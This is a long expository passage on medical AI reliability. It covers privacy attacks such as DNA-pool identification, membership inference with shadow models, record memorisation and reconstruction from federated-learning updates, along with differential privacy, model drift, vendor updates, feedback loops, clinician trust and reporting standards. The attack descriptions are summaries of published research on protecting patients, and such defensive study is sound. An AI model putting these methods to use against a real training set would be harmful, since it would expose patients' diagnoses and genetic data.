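Hospitals can start with local testing, records of where data came from, and limits on what a model can do without approval, all of which reduce the harm from both honest mistakes and deliberate attacks. Adversarial training is harder to justify in a hospital that controls its own scanners, because it lowers accuracy for every patient. An insurer that pays claims based on photographs has a better reason to use it, because the clinic that supplies the photographs also receives the money and could gain by altering them.

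## What can a trained model reveal about the people in its data?

An attacker might want to learn about the patients whose records trained a model, rather than make it give a wrong answer as in the previous section. A person can't replace a leaked genome, and the leak also exposes relatives who never agreed to take part, because people share about half of their DNA with each parent and child.

Removing names doesn't always protect patients. A head MRI contains the outline of the face. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* that somebody could match this outline with public photographs. A rare diagnosis can single a person out even in a plain list of codes.

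### One person's DNA in a pool of hundreds

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that averages of a group's DNA data can reveal whether a particular person was in the group. Geneticists look for the causes of a disease by comparing people who have it with people who don't, at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA commonly differs by one letter. They used to publish the averages for each group freely because they believed that averages hid individuals.

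Their test requires a DNA profile of the person in question and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. Everyone has two copies of most positions, so the share of a person's copies with a given letter, Y, is 0, 0.5 or 1. If M is the average share in the pool and P the average in the reference population, the test calculates for each position:

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

If both of a person's copies have the letter A, compared with 30% of copies in the reference population and 31% in the pool, then D is 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01, so the person is slightly closer to the pool. One such difference is not evidence that the person is in the pool, because chance often produces larger ones. But if they are in the pool, their DNA has shifted every average slightly towards their own, and over 500,000 positions these small shifts add up while the chance differences mostly cancel.

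Homer and colleagues identified every contributor to their laboratory DNA mixtures of more than 40 people, with no false positives, even though some had contributed well under 1% of the DNA. In simulations, 50,000 DNA positions were enough to detect one person among 1,000. In mixtures of two people, the test also flagged the contributors' parents, so a parent's profile can reveal that a child took part.

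The US National Institutes of Health removed such averages from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared. In a fact sheet, NIH (2008) explained that an attacker would need data on at least 10,000 positions in the person's DNA from another source and would learn only that the person was in the dataset. However, if everyone in the dataset has the same disease, being in it reveals the person's diagnosis. The removal also made research results harder to check, which was why journals had required researchers to publish these averages.

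NIH reopened most of the data in November 2018. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) reports no known case of anyone using the averages to identify a participant, except in research that set out to show it was possible. Extra protection remained available for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because someone who identified a participant could keep it secret, but it covers ten years in which researchers kept publishing similar averages elsewhere.

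### Membership inference

Working out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data is called membership inference. Attacks on trained models exploit the tendency of a model to be more confident about records it trained on. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the standard method, which dates from 2017:

1. Train several "shadow" models on similar data that the attacker controls.
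2. Record their outputs for records they trained on and for other records.
3. Train a classifier to tell these two sets of outputs apart.
4. Give the target model the person's record, and run the classifier on its output.

Small hospital datasets are more vulnerable because models tend to fit them more closely. But good performance on new patients doesn't rule out a leak. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), an audit of models that analyze heart tracings, cites studies in which models revealed whether someone's data was used in training, despite showing none of the usual signs of overfitting.

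Average results can also hide the risk to a few people. Suppose an attack recognises 10 of 1,000 training patients with certainty and only guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though those ten patients are fully exposed. They are likely to be unusual, because a model can learn a common illness from thousands of similar records but has only one example of a unique one. A more useful measure is how many training patients an attack can identify with almost no false alarms.

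### Tests of models trained on health records

A model can also memorise a record and reproduce parts of it, which is hard to tell apart from making a prediction based on medical knowledge. A model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. But if it predicts tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain, it may be reproducing one patient's record.

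*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tests EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records without names. Each record is a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. The researchers gave the model the start of a training patient's record, leaving out any code directly related to a sensitive condition, and checked whether that condition appeared in more than 30% of the model's continuations.

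When the researchers supplied only the patient's age, this never happened. When they supplied 50 codes, the model flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions, and 72% of them had one. Many of these predictions may come from ordinary inference rather than memorization. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. The researchers were more suspicious when the model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little except falls and a short emergency visit. But heavy drinking often causes falls, so the model may have inferred this too.

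A comparison with patients outside the training data can help settle such cases. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They then gave it the shortest opening of a record that matched only one patient and counted how often it produced a diagnosis of depression. For a second model, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. A model can predict such a label better than chance only if it has memorised the patient's record.

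| Test | Training patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Depression predicted, patients who have it | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Depression predicted, patients who don't | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Random label recovered (AUC) | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Random label recovered, model trained on only 1,000 patients (AUC) | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The model did not reveal depression more often for the patients it had trained on. The random labels show that it memorised a little about them, but it recovered few labels with high confidence. The last row confirms that the test can detect strong memorisation. The depression test could have missed some leaks, because the openings were short and the diagnosis may come much later in a record than the model's continuation reached.

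Models trained on doctors' notes are more worrying. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health that still contained identifying details. In 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 of these details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may be doctors' names, and the count doesn't show how many patients a stranger could identify. Even so, the leak is much clearer than in either of the MIMIC-IV studies.

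Removing identifiers before training doesn't fully solve the problem, because software misses some of them. In 200 responses that Li and colleagues checked by hand, the detection software had missed 30 identifying details, although 23 of these were only the patient's sex. The responses also contained 98 other sensitive details, such as drug use and family circumstances. Stopping the training early wouldn't have solved the problem either, because in a similar model memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

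Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that how much a leak matters depends on what the attacker must already know and what the model adds. An attacker who has the first 50 codes of a patient's record already knows a lot about that patient, and an ordinary data breach is often an easier way to get the rest. A model that produced a real patient's note in response to a general request would be far more dangerous, because anyone could make that request.

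### Sharing updates or synthetic records instead

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. A central server sends the model to each hospital, which calculates how its own patients' data would change the model's parameters. The server then averages these updates and repeats the process.

The updates can still contain the data. Suppose a simple model multiplies each pixel of an image by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and compares the total with the right answer. For a single image, the update to each weight is proportional to the error times that pixel's value, and the update to the constant is proportional to the error alone. Anyone who sees these updates can recover every pixel by dividing each weight's update by the constant's update.

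Ziller and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of this attack on three collections of medical images. A dishonest server that chose the model's design and requested updates for one image at a time could reconstruct nearly all the images perfectly. When each update combined 3,328 images, as in normal training on the largest collection, it could reconstruct fewer than 5%. A hospital could detect such a server by inspecting the model's design. Software can also combine the hospitals' updates so that the server receives only their total. But the finished model is still vulnerable to membership inference because it has learned from the same patients.

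Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. They let researchers test software and explore broad patterns without handling real records. However, the model is trained on real patients' records and may copy some of them. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite a study in which image generators memorised patients' scans.

Developers often check for copying by measuring how far synthetic records are from the nearest real ones, but a few records can be near-copies even when the average distance is large. Leaving out rare cases lowers this risk but makes the data less useful for studying rare diseases. Synthetic genomes that reproduced a group's averages accurately enough could also be vulnerable to Homer and colleagues' test, even if none of them copied a real person.

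### A mathematical limit on what leaks

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a training procedure outputs. Let A be the procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs:

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Developers usually meet the condition by calculating each record's update separately, shrinking any update above a fixed size, and adding random noise to the total.

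If δ is 0, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a person was in the data by at most e^ε. Suppose the attacker initially puts the probability at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 ÷ 99 = 0.027, or a probability of about 2.7%.

| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
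| 3 | 20.1 | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. They hold whatever else the attacker knows, which is a great advantage over removing names. But they apply to one record at a time, so a patient with four scans in the data has a total budget of 4ε. They also don't stop anyone from applying general findings to a person. If a model shows that smokers get more lung cancer, an insurer can use that against a smoker who was never in the data.

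### How much accuracy does privacy cost?

Ziller and colleagues trained models with different privacy budgets on three datasets: more than 1.3 million scans of several kinds, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, and 131 CT scans of livers. For the first two datasets, the table gives a correlation between predictions and truth, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect predictions. For the liver scans, it gives the overlap between the predicted and true outlines.

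| Privacy budget | Mixed scans | Skin lesions | Liver outline | Liver tumour outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 65.0% | 15.6% | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| ε = 8 | 68.8% | 37.5% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| ε = 10⁹ or more | 70.8% | 52.0% | 91.2% | 29.7% |
| No differential privacy | 71.8% | 51.7% | 91.6% | 28.4% |

A model trained on over a million images loses fairly little accuracy even under a strict privacy budget. But a budget of 8 makes a model trained on 131 scans useless for finding tumours, and most medical datasets are closer to that size.

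Ziller and colleagues argue that such strict budgets are often unnecessary because the theory assumes an unrealistic attacker. At ε = 8, the worst-case limit allows an attacker to reconstruct up to 18% of the liver scans, but it assumes the attacker already has the scan and only needs to confirm a match. The dishonest server described above, which has to reconstruct scans it has never seen, recovered none at ε = 8 or even at a budget of a billion. Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without at least very loose differential privacy.

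Adding a little noise is clearly better than adding none if it barely reduces accuracy. But at a privacy budget of a billion, the inequality guarantees practically nothing. The only evidence of protection is that the attacks tried so far have failed, and the researchers warn that future attacks may do better. They also consider membership inference to have very little practical relevance. That is harder to accept for a model trained only on cancer or HIV patients, because an attacker who has someone's scan or DNA profile may not know the diagnosis that membership would reveal.

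### When privacy makes models less reliable

The noise added for differential privacy does the most harm to what a model learns about small groups. If each patient can change a total by at most 1 and the noise typically changes it by 50, a pattern shared by 10,000 patients can still stand out, but one found in only 20 is hidden. The model therefore loses the most accuracy for unusual patients, who are also the most likely to have their data revealed without differential privacy.

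The liver results fit this explanation, since the model's outlines of small tumours lost far more accuracy than its outlines of whole livers. But the results don't measure accuracy by patient group. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023), a paper on medical imaging, cites earlier work finding that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. A hospital that uses differential privacy should check accuracy for each group separately, as it should to catch the hidden subgroup failures described earlier.

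Restricting access to data also makes it harder to find out whether a model works, because researchers can't validate it on another hospital's patients if that hospital won't share their records. Restricted access even hinders research on privacy. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose EHRMamba2 partly because its training data were public, which let them test it on patients whose records it was trained on. Most comparable models were trained on private records that outsiders can't check.

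A hospital can avoid much of this conflict in external validation by running the model on its own computers and publishing only the results. An AUC calculated from thousands of patients reveals very little about any of them. Results for a group of five patients with a rare disease could reveal much more, and evidence is already scarcest for such patients.

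## What changes once a model is in daily use?

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients learns how well the model worked in the past. Once staff rely on it, the patients, the equipment and the software can all change. Staff may also come to trust the model too much or stop looking at it. If the model leads to better treatment, it changes the outcomes the hospital would use to check it.

### How accuracy declines

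The distribution shifts that occur between hospitals can also occur over time at a single hospital. A new scanner changes the images. A better treatment lowers the risk for patients whose records look the same as before. A new coding rule can change the recorded diagnosis even though the patients are no different, and a new disease such as COVID-19 can cause several of these changes at once.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, measured the decline at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Their model uses what a nurse records on a child's arrival to estimate the probability that the child will need a bed. The sum of these probabilities for a day's patients forecasts how many beds the hospital will need. The researchers trained the model on records from July 2018 to June 2019 and ran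 it through the next five years of records as if it were in use. They left one version unchanged and retrained others at intervals from one week to three years.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, never retrained | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| AUC, retrained weekly | 0.851 | 0.838 |
| Average daily error, never retrained | 2.7 beds | 10.6 beds |
| Average daily error, retrained weekly | 2.5 beds | 1.8 beds |

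By 2024 the unchanged model's error was more than a quarter of the roughly 38 daily admissions, mostly because it forecast too few. Over the five years, monthly retraining was about as accurate as weekly retraining, with an average error of 2.7 beds compared with 2.6, and needed a quarter of the computing.

The AUC fell only slightly while the bed error almost quadrupled, because the model could still rank the children but its probabilities had become too low. In a similar earlier study, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model's AUC rose from 0.860 to 0.875 while its daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 was measured on the model's training data, so the comparison exaggerates the decline. Even so, a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

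Updating a model doesn't always restore its accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models, which predicted death, readmission and pneumonia, from 2014 to 2023. A monitoring system triggered an update whenever a model's calibration drifted, which happened twice for the death model, six times for the readmission model and four times for the pneumonia model. The updates restored the readmission model's calibration and accuracy. The death and pneumonia models were only recalibrated, which adjusts a model's probabilities without training it to recognize new patterns. This kept their calibration stable but did not restore their lost accuracy.

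### Updates from the vendor

A model can also change because its maker replaces it with a new version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, a commercial model for breast screening, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, and the table shows how often each version gave a 10.

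| Examinations given a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed later, between screenings | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms raised by radiologists | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version had a higher AUC, and most hospitals would want it. But the two rows that rose clearly both concern women whom radiologists had recalled for more tests, so part of the change may be that the model's scores now match radiologists' decisions more often, including the wrong ones. The new version was no better at giving the top score to cancers that screening had missed, where a second opinion would help most, though some of those cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram.

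Individual women's scores can also change when the totals stay almost identical. With the new version, 23 of the 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings moved up to a score of 10, and 24 dropped below 10. A hospital that gives extra attention only to examinations with the top score would handle 47 of these women differently after the update.

A hospital that hears about an update in advance can repeat this kind of comparison on its own stored images. It may get no warning if the model runs on the vendor's computers, as many language models do. Rerunning a fixed set of old cases every week would reveal an unannounced update, though not a change in the patients, since any large change in the answers must come from the software.

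### Monitoring when the answer arrives late

The Perth hospital could retrain every week because it soon knew whether each child had been admitted. Breast screening results take much longer to confirm. Larsen and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed up to 24 months after a negative screening, so a hospital that installs a faulty update today won't have a full count of the missed cancers for two years.

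A centre also has few cancers to count, as a small hospital does in local validation. About 8 in every 1,000 examinations in the Norwegian data involved a cancer, so a centre with 10,000 examinations a year would have about 80. With so few, a real drop of 10 percentage points in sensitivity could be mistaken for chance variation, even after the two-year wait.

Hospitals can get a faster but less direct warning by monitoring the model's inputs and scores. Williams and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish patients in the original training year from those seen between 2022 and 2024, and its AUC was 0.92 to 0.99. The unchanged model got worse over the same period. But a shift in the inputs doesn't prove that a model is making more mistakes, and people who monitor it would learn to ignore the alarms if many were false.

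A trial run in which nobody acts on the model's output can catch some problems before they affect patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports such a run of Google's mammography model on 9,266 cases at 12 British screening sites. The researchers found a distribution shift that required new thresholds. The study measured accuracy separately, on old mammograms with 39 months of follow-up.

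A hospital can also ask experts to label a random sample of recent cases, then combine their labels with the model's predictions using the correction method described earlier. This works for a scan that a specialist can reread, but not for a forecast of something that hasn't happened yet. Few vendors seem to plan for any of this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator, had a plan for surveillance after release.

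### When a correct alert looks false

Even prompt and complete outcome data can mislead, because a useful model changes the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Of those 100, 40 will get dangerously ill unless treated, and 10 of the other 900 will also get ill. Staff then start to treat everyone the model flags, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the illness in that group.

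| Among 1,000 patients | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who get ill | 40 | 10 |
| Other patients who get ill | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| AUC of the alert | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The model flags the same patients in both columns. Its alerts have prevented 30 illnesses, but those 30 alerts appear in the records as false alarms. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might switch the model off.

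Retraining could do the same damage automatically. In the new records, the kind of patients the model flagged have a 10% risk instead of 40%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 20%, the retrained model will stop flagging them, staff will stop treating them, and the 30 illnesses will return. The Perth simulation couldn't show this problem because nobody had acted on the forecasts.

The reverse can also happen, and it is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to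 radiotherapy, so the hospital stops giving it to the patients who benefit most.

In an invented example, when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, compared with 40% of an equal number with fast-growing tumours. If the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the fast-growing group, their survival drops to 20%. An extra 20 in every 100 of those patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the hospital's decision made its prediction that they would do badly more accurate.

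A change in AUC therefore means little unless the hospital also knows how treatment has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think this may be relevant to disappointing results such as those of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to act on its predictions, using the model has not changed outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. In the example with the 100 alerts, calibration got worse because the treatment worked.

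The proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the paper's numerical experiments did not assume extreme treatment effects and still produced harmful models whose AUCs rose.

Harmful predictions can also be hard to correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients when a model predicts they have less than a 10% chance of survival. If the technology improves, some of these patients might benefit from it, but the hospital wouldn't find out because it no longer offers them the machine.

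Comparing patients' outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is better than tracking its accuracy, but other things may have changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which clinicians get the model and compare outcomes between the two groups' patients.

### Ignored alerts, misplaced trust and lost skill

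A model can improve outcomes only if people act on its advice, and they often don't. In four studies covered by the review *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, clinicians overrode 12% to 38% of alerts. Some of those overrides were surely correct. But when most alerts are false, as with the sepsis models, staff can get into the habit of dismissing them all, which is called alert fatigue.

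People may also stop using a tool that gives good advice. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, yet doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

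Each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28%. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to tiredness. That could explain the decline within a shift, but the decline from week to week probably had another cause, since shifts don't usually get longer over a month. Doctors may have found that they seldom learned anything new from the tool. They were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing the cases where they thought it was worth the time.

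Clinicians can also make the opposite error and follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. Experience helped here, but it didn't clearly protect the physicians who used the misleading chatbot described earlier.

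Clinicians may also rely on a tool without checking it because checking takes time. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint about software that summarises patients' records in a seven-hospital system. An automated detector flagged 11.8% of the statements in the software's summaries as unsupported, and 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed said they were comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification. The detector makes mistakes, and clinicians may not act as they reported in the survey.

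Heavy use could also weaken the skills clinicians need to catch a model's errors. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. Among colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

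A drop of six percentage points matters, because doctors who miss more adenomas leave more patients at risk of cancer. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been rushed. And if the AI did cause the drop, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have concentrated less once they were used to having help.

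### Do patients do better?

The most direct evidence on language models comes from a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, run by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to ask. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for problems that needed review.

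The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted estimate is better, and it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

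The tool did improve the officers' notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. This is weaker evidence of better care than Agweyu and colleagues think. They consider it strong, but the tool works by commenting on the notes, so the notes could improve more than the treatment does. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure.

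The officers' response to red alerts may help explain the small effect. Experts reviewed 1,000 alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's decision justified in only 284 cases. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, the other 484 unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice.

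The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Failures were rarer than expected, Penda already audited its officers' work, and officers in the same clinic could share what they had learned. Detecting a difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so even a small benefit might be worth having.

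The strongest results in favour of a tool come from breast screening. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled no more women for further tests. However, the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the analysis didn't capture.

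The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, avoided this problem by randomly assigning more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk score. This approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and required 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The more important result, from 2026, is that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but it is good evidence that radiologists didn't miss more cancers with fewer readings.

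Decision support has also had some success outside screening. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a study of 6,848 pneumonia patients in which the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support. The review found that systems built into the clinical workflow tended to work better than those that only displayed alerts.

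These results apply to the versions that the researchers tested. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the maker released version 2.1 for clinical use in December 2024. The comparison by Larsen and colleagues suggests that the newer version would do at least as well, but their study used stored mammograms, and no radiologist saw the new scores before deciding whom to recall.

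## Which research programmes and rules address these failures, and what have they achieved?

Most hospitals can't run a trial like MASAI before they buy a model, so they depend on published papers, independent tests and regulators. Researchers and governments have tried to make all three more trustworthy. Most of their efforts address real problems, but there is very little evidence that these efforts have made models fail less often.

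### Reporting and appraisal standards

A reporting standard lists what a paper should report, which can make mistakes easier to find but can't prevent them. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current standard for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It has 27 items and replaces a 2015 version, TRIPOD, which mainly covered older statistical methods. Researchers should now report, for example, how they chose the sample size, whether they checked the model's fairness and whether they share their code.

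*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge the quality of a study, which can be poor even when the paper reports everything. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients and data sources, the model's inputs, the outcome and the analysis. For example, researchers who openly state that they chose the genes for their model using all the patients, including the test patients, would satisfy a reporting standard on that point, but a PROBAST+AI reviewer should mark the study down.

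*REFORMS* (2024) is a checklist for machine learning in any science, with 32 items in eight sections. Nineteen researchers from several fields, including Kapoor and Narayanan, agreed on it. In one section, authors must justify their claim that the study has no leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan had found that existing checklists didn't address this. In AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, the checklist's creators say that a checklist is "far from enough". *DOME Registry* describes a similar set of recommendations for biology.

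The best evidence on whether such standards work comes from *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020), which compared papers from seven leading medical journals before and after the 2015 version of TRIPOD was published.

| | 2012–2014 (32 papers) | 2016–2017 (38 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD items reported | 74% | 76% |
| Papers that measured calibration | 66% | 87% |
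| Papers that developed a model and validated it externally | 31% | 39% |
| Papers that filled in missing data by the recommended method | 38% | 50% |

Reporting hardly changed, and the difference of two percentage points could be chance. Papers that cited TRIPOD did no better than papers that didn't, and journals that required it did no better than others. Methods improved, but TRIPOD mainly covers reporting, and statisticians were also campaigning for better methods in other ways. The later papers also included far fewer diagnostic models. The study can't separate these causes, and two years may be too short for a new standard to take hold.

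Early results for TRIPOD+AI are no more encouraging. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* examined 522 orthopaedic surgery abstracts from before and after the new standard. No abstract from either period met all four criteria it checked. The share that reported both the number of patients and the number of outcomes rose from 32.7% to 39.9%, but this increase could be due to chance.

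Other reviews measure how completely papers report their work, but don't show whether the standard helped. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) found that machine-learning studies met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items, while studies using older methods met 38.1% of the original TRIPOD items. This isn't a fair test of either the standard or machine learning, because the two checklists differ and nearly all of the studies came out before TRIPOD+AI existed. Two other 2026 reviews reported higher figures. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* found an average of 54.3% across 13 studies of chronic lung disease, and *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* found a median of 64.8% across 30 studies of oesophageal cancer. These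 reviews cover different diseases and score the checklist differently, so they don't show a trend.

Poor reporting also makes appraisal harder. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST partly because the papers it reviewed left out so much that the new tool would mostly have measured missing information. Reporting may be worse in research on language models. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, 211 of 216 studies of medical text summarisation didn't refer to any reporting standard.

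Journals could probably achieve more by requiring code and data than by requiring another form to fill in, since the leakage in the civil war papers was discovered only when somebody reran the analysis.

### Blind tests

Protein scientists have a much stronger way to test a claim. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run a contest every two years since 1994:

1. Laboratories that have measured a protein's structure, or are about to, hold back the result and give the organisers the amino-acid sequence.
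2. The organisers send the sequence to the teams, who submit predicted structures by a deadline.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structure, without knowing which team made which prediction.
4. The organisers publish everybody's results.

The main score runs from 0 to 100. If P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1 Å of their true position, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å, then:

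Score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

For the hardest proteins, the winning team's median score was about 40 or less in every contest through 2016. AlphaFold's first version scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Its median score across all proteins that year was 92.4, and scientists consider a score of about 90 comparable in accuracy to a laboratory measurement.

People believed this result quickly because most of the usual doubts didn't apply. The answers weren't public, so they couldn't have leaked into the training data. DeepMind hadn't chosen the proteins or the score, and it couldn't have hidden its failures. Progress in earlier contests had also been slow, which made it unlikely that the 2020 proteins were just easy.

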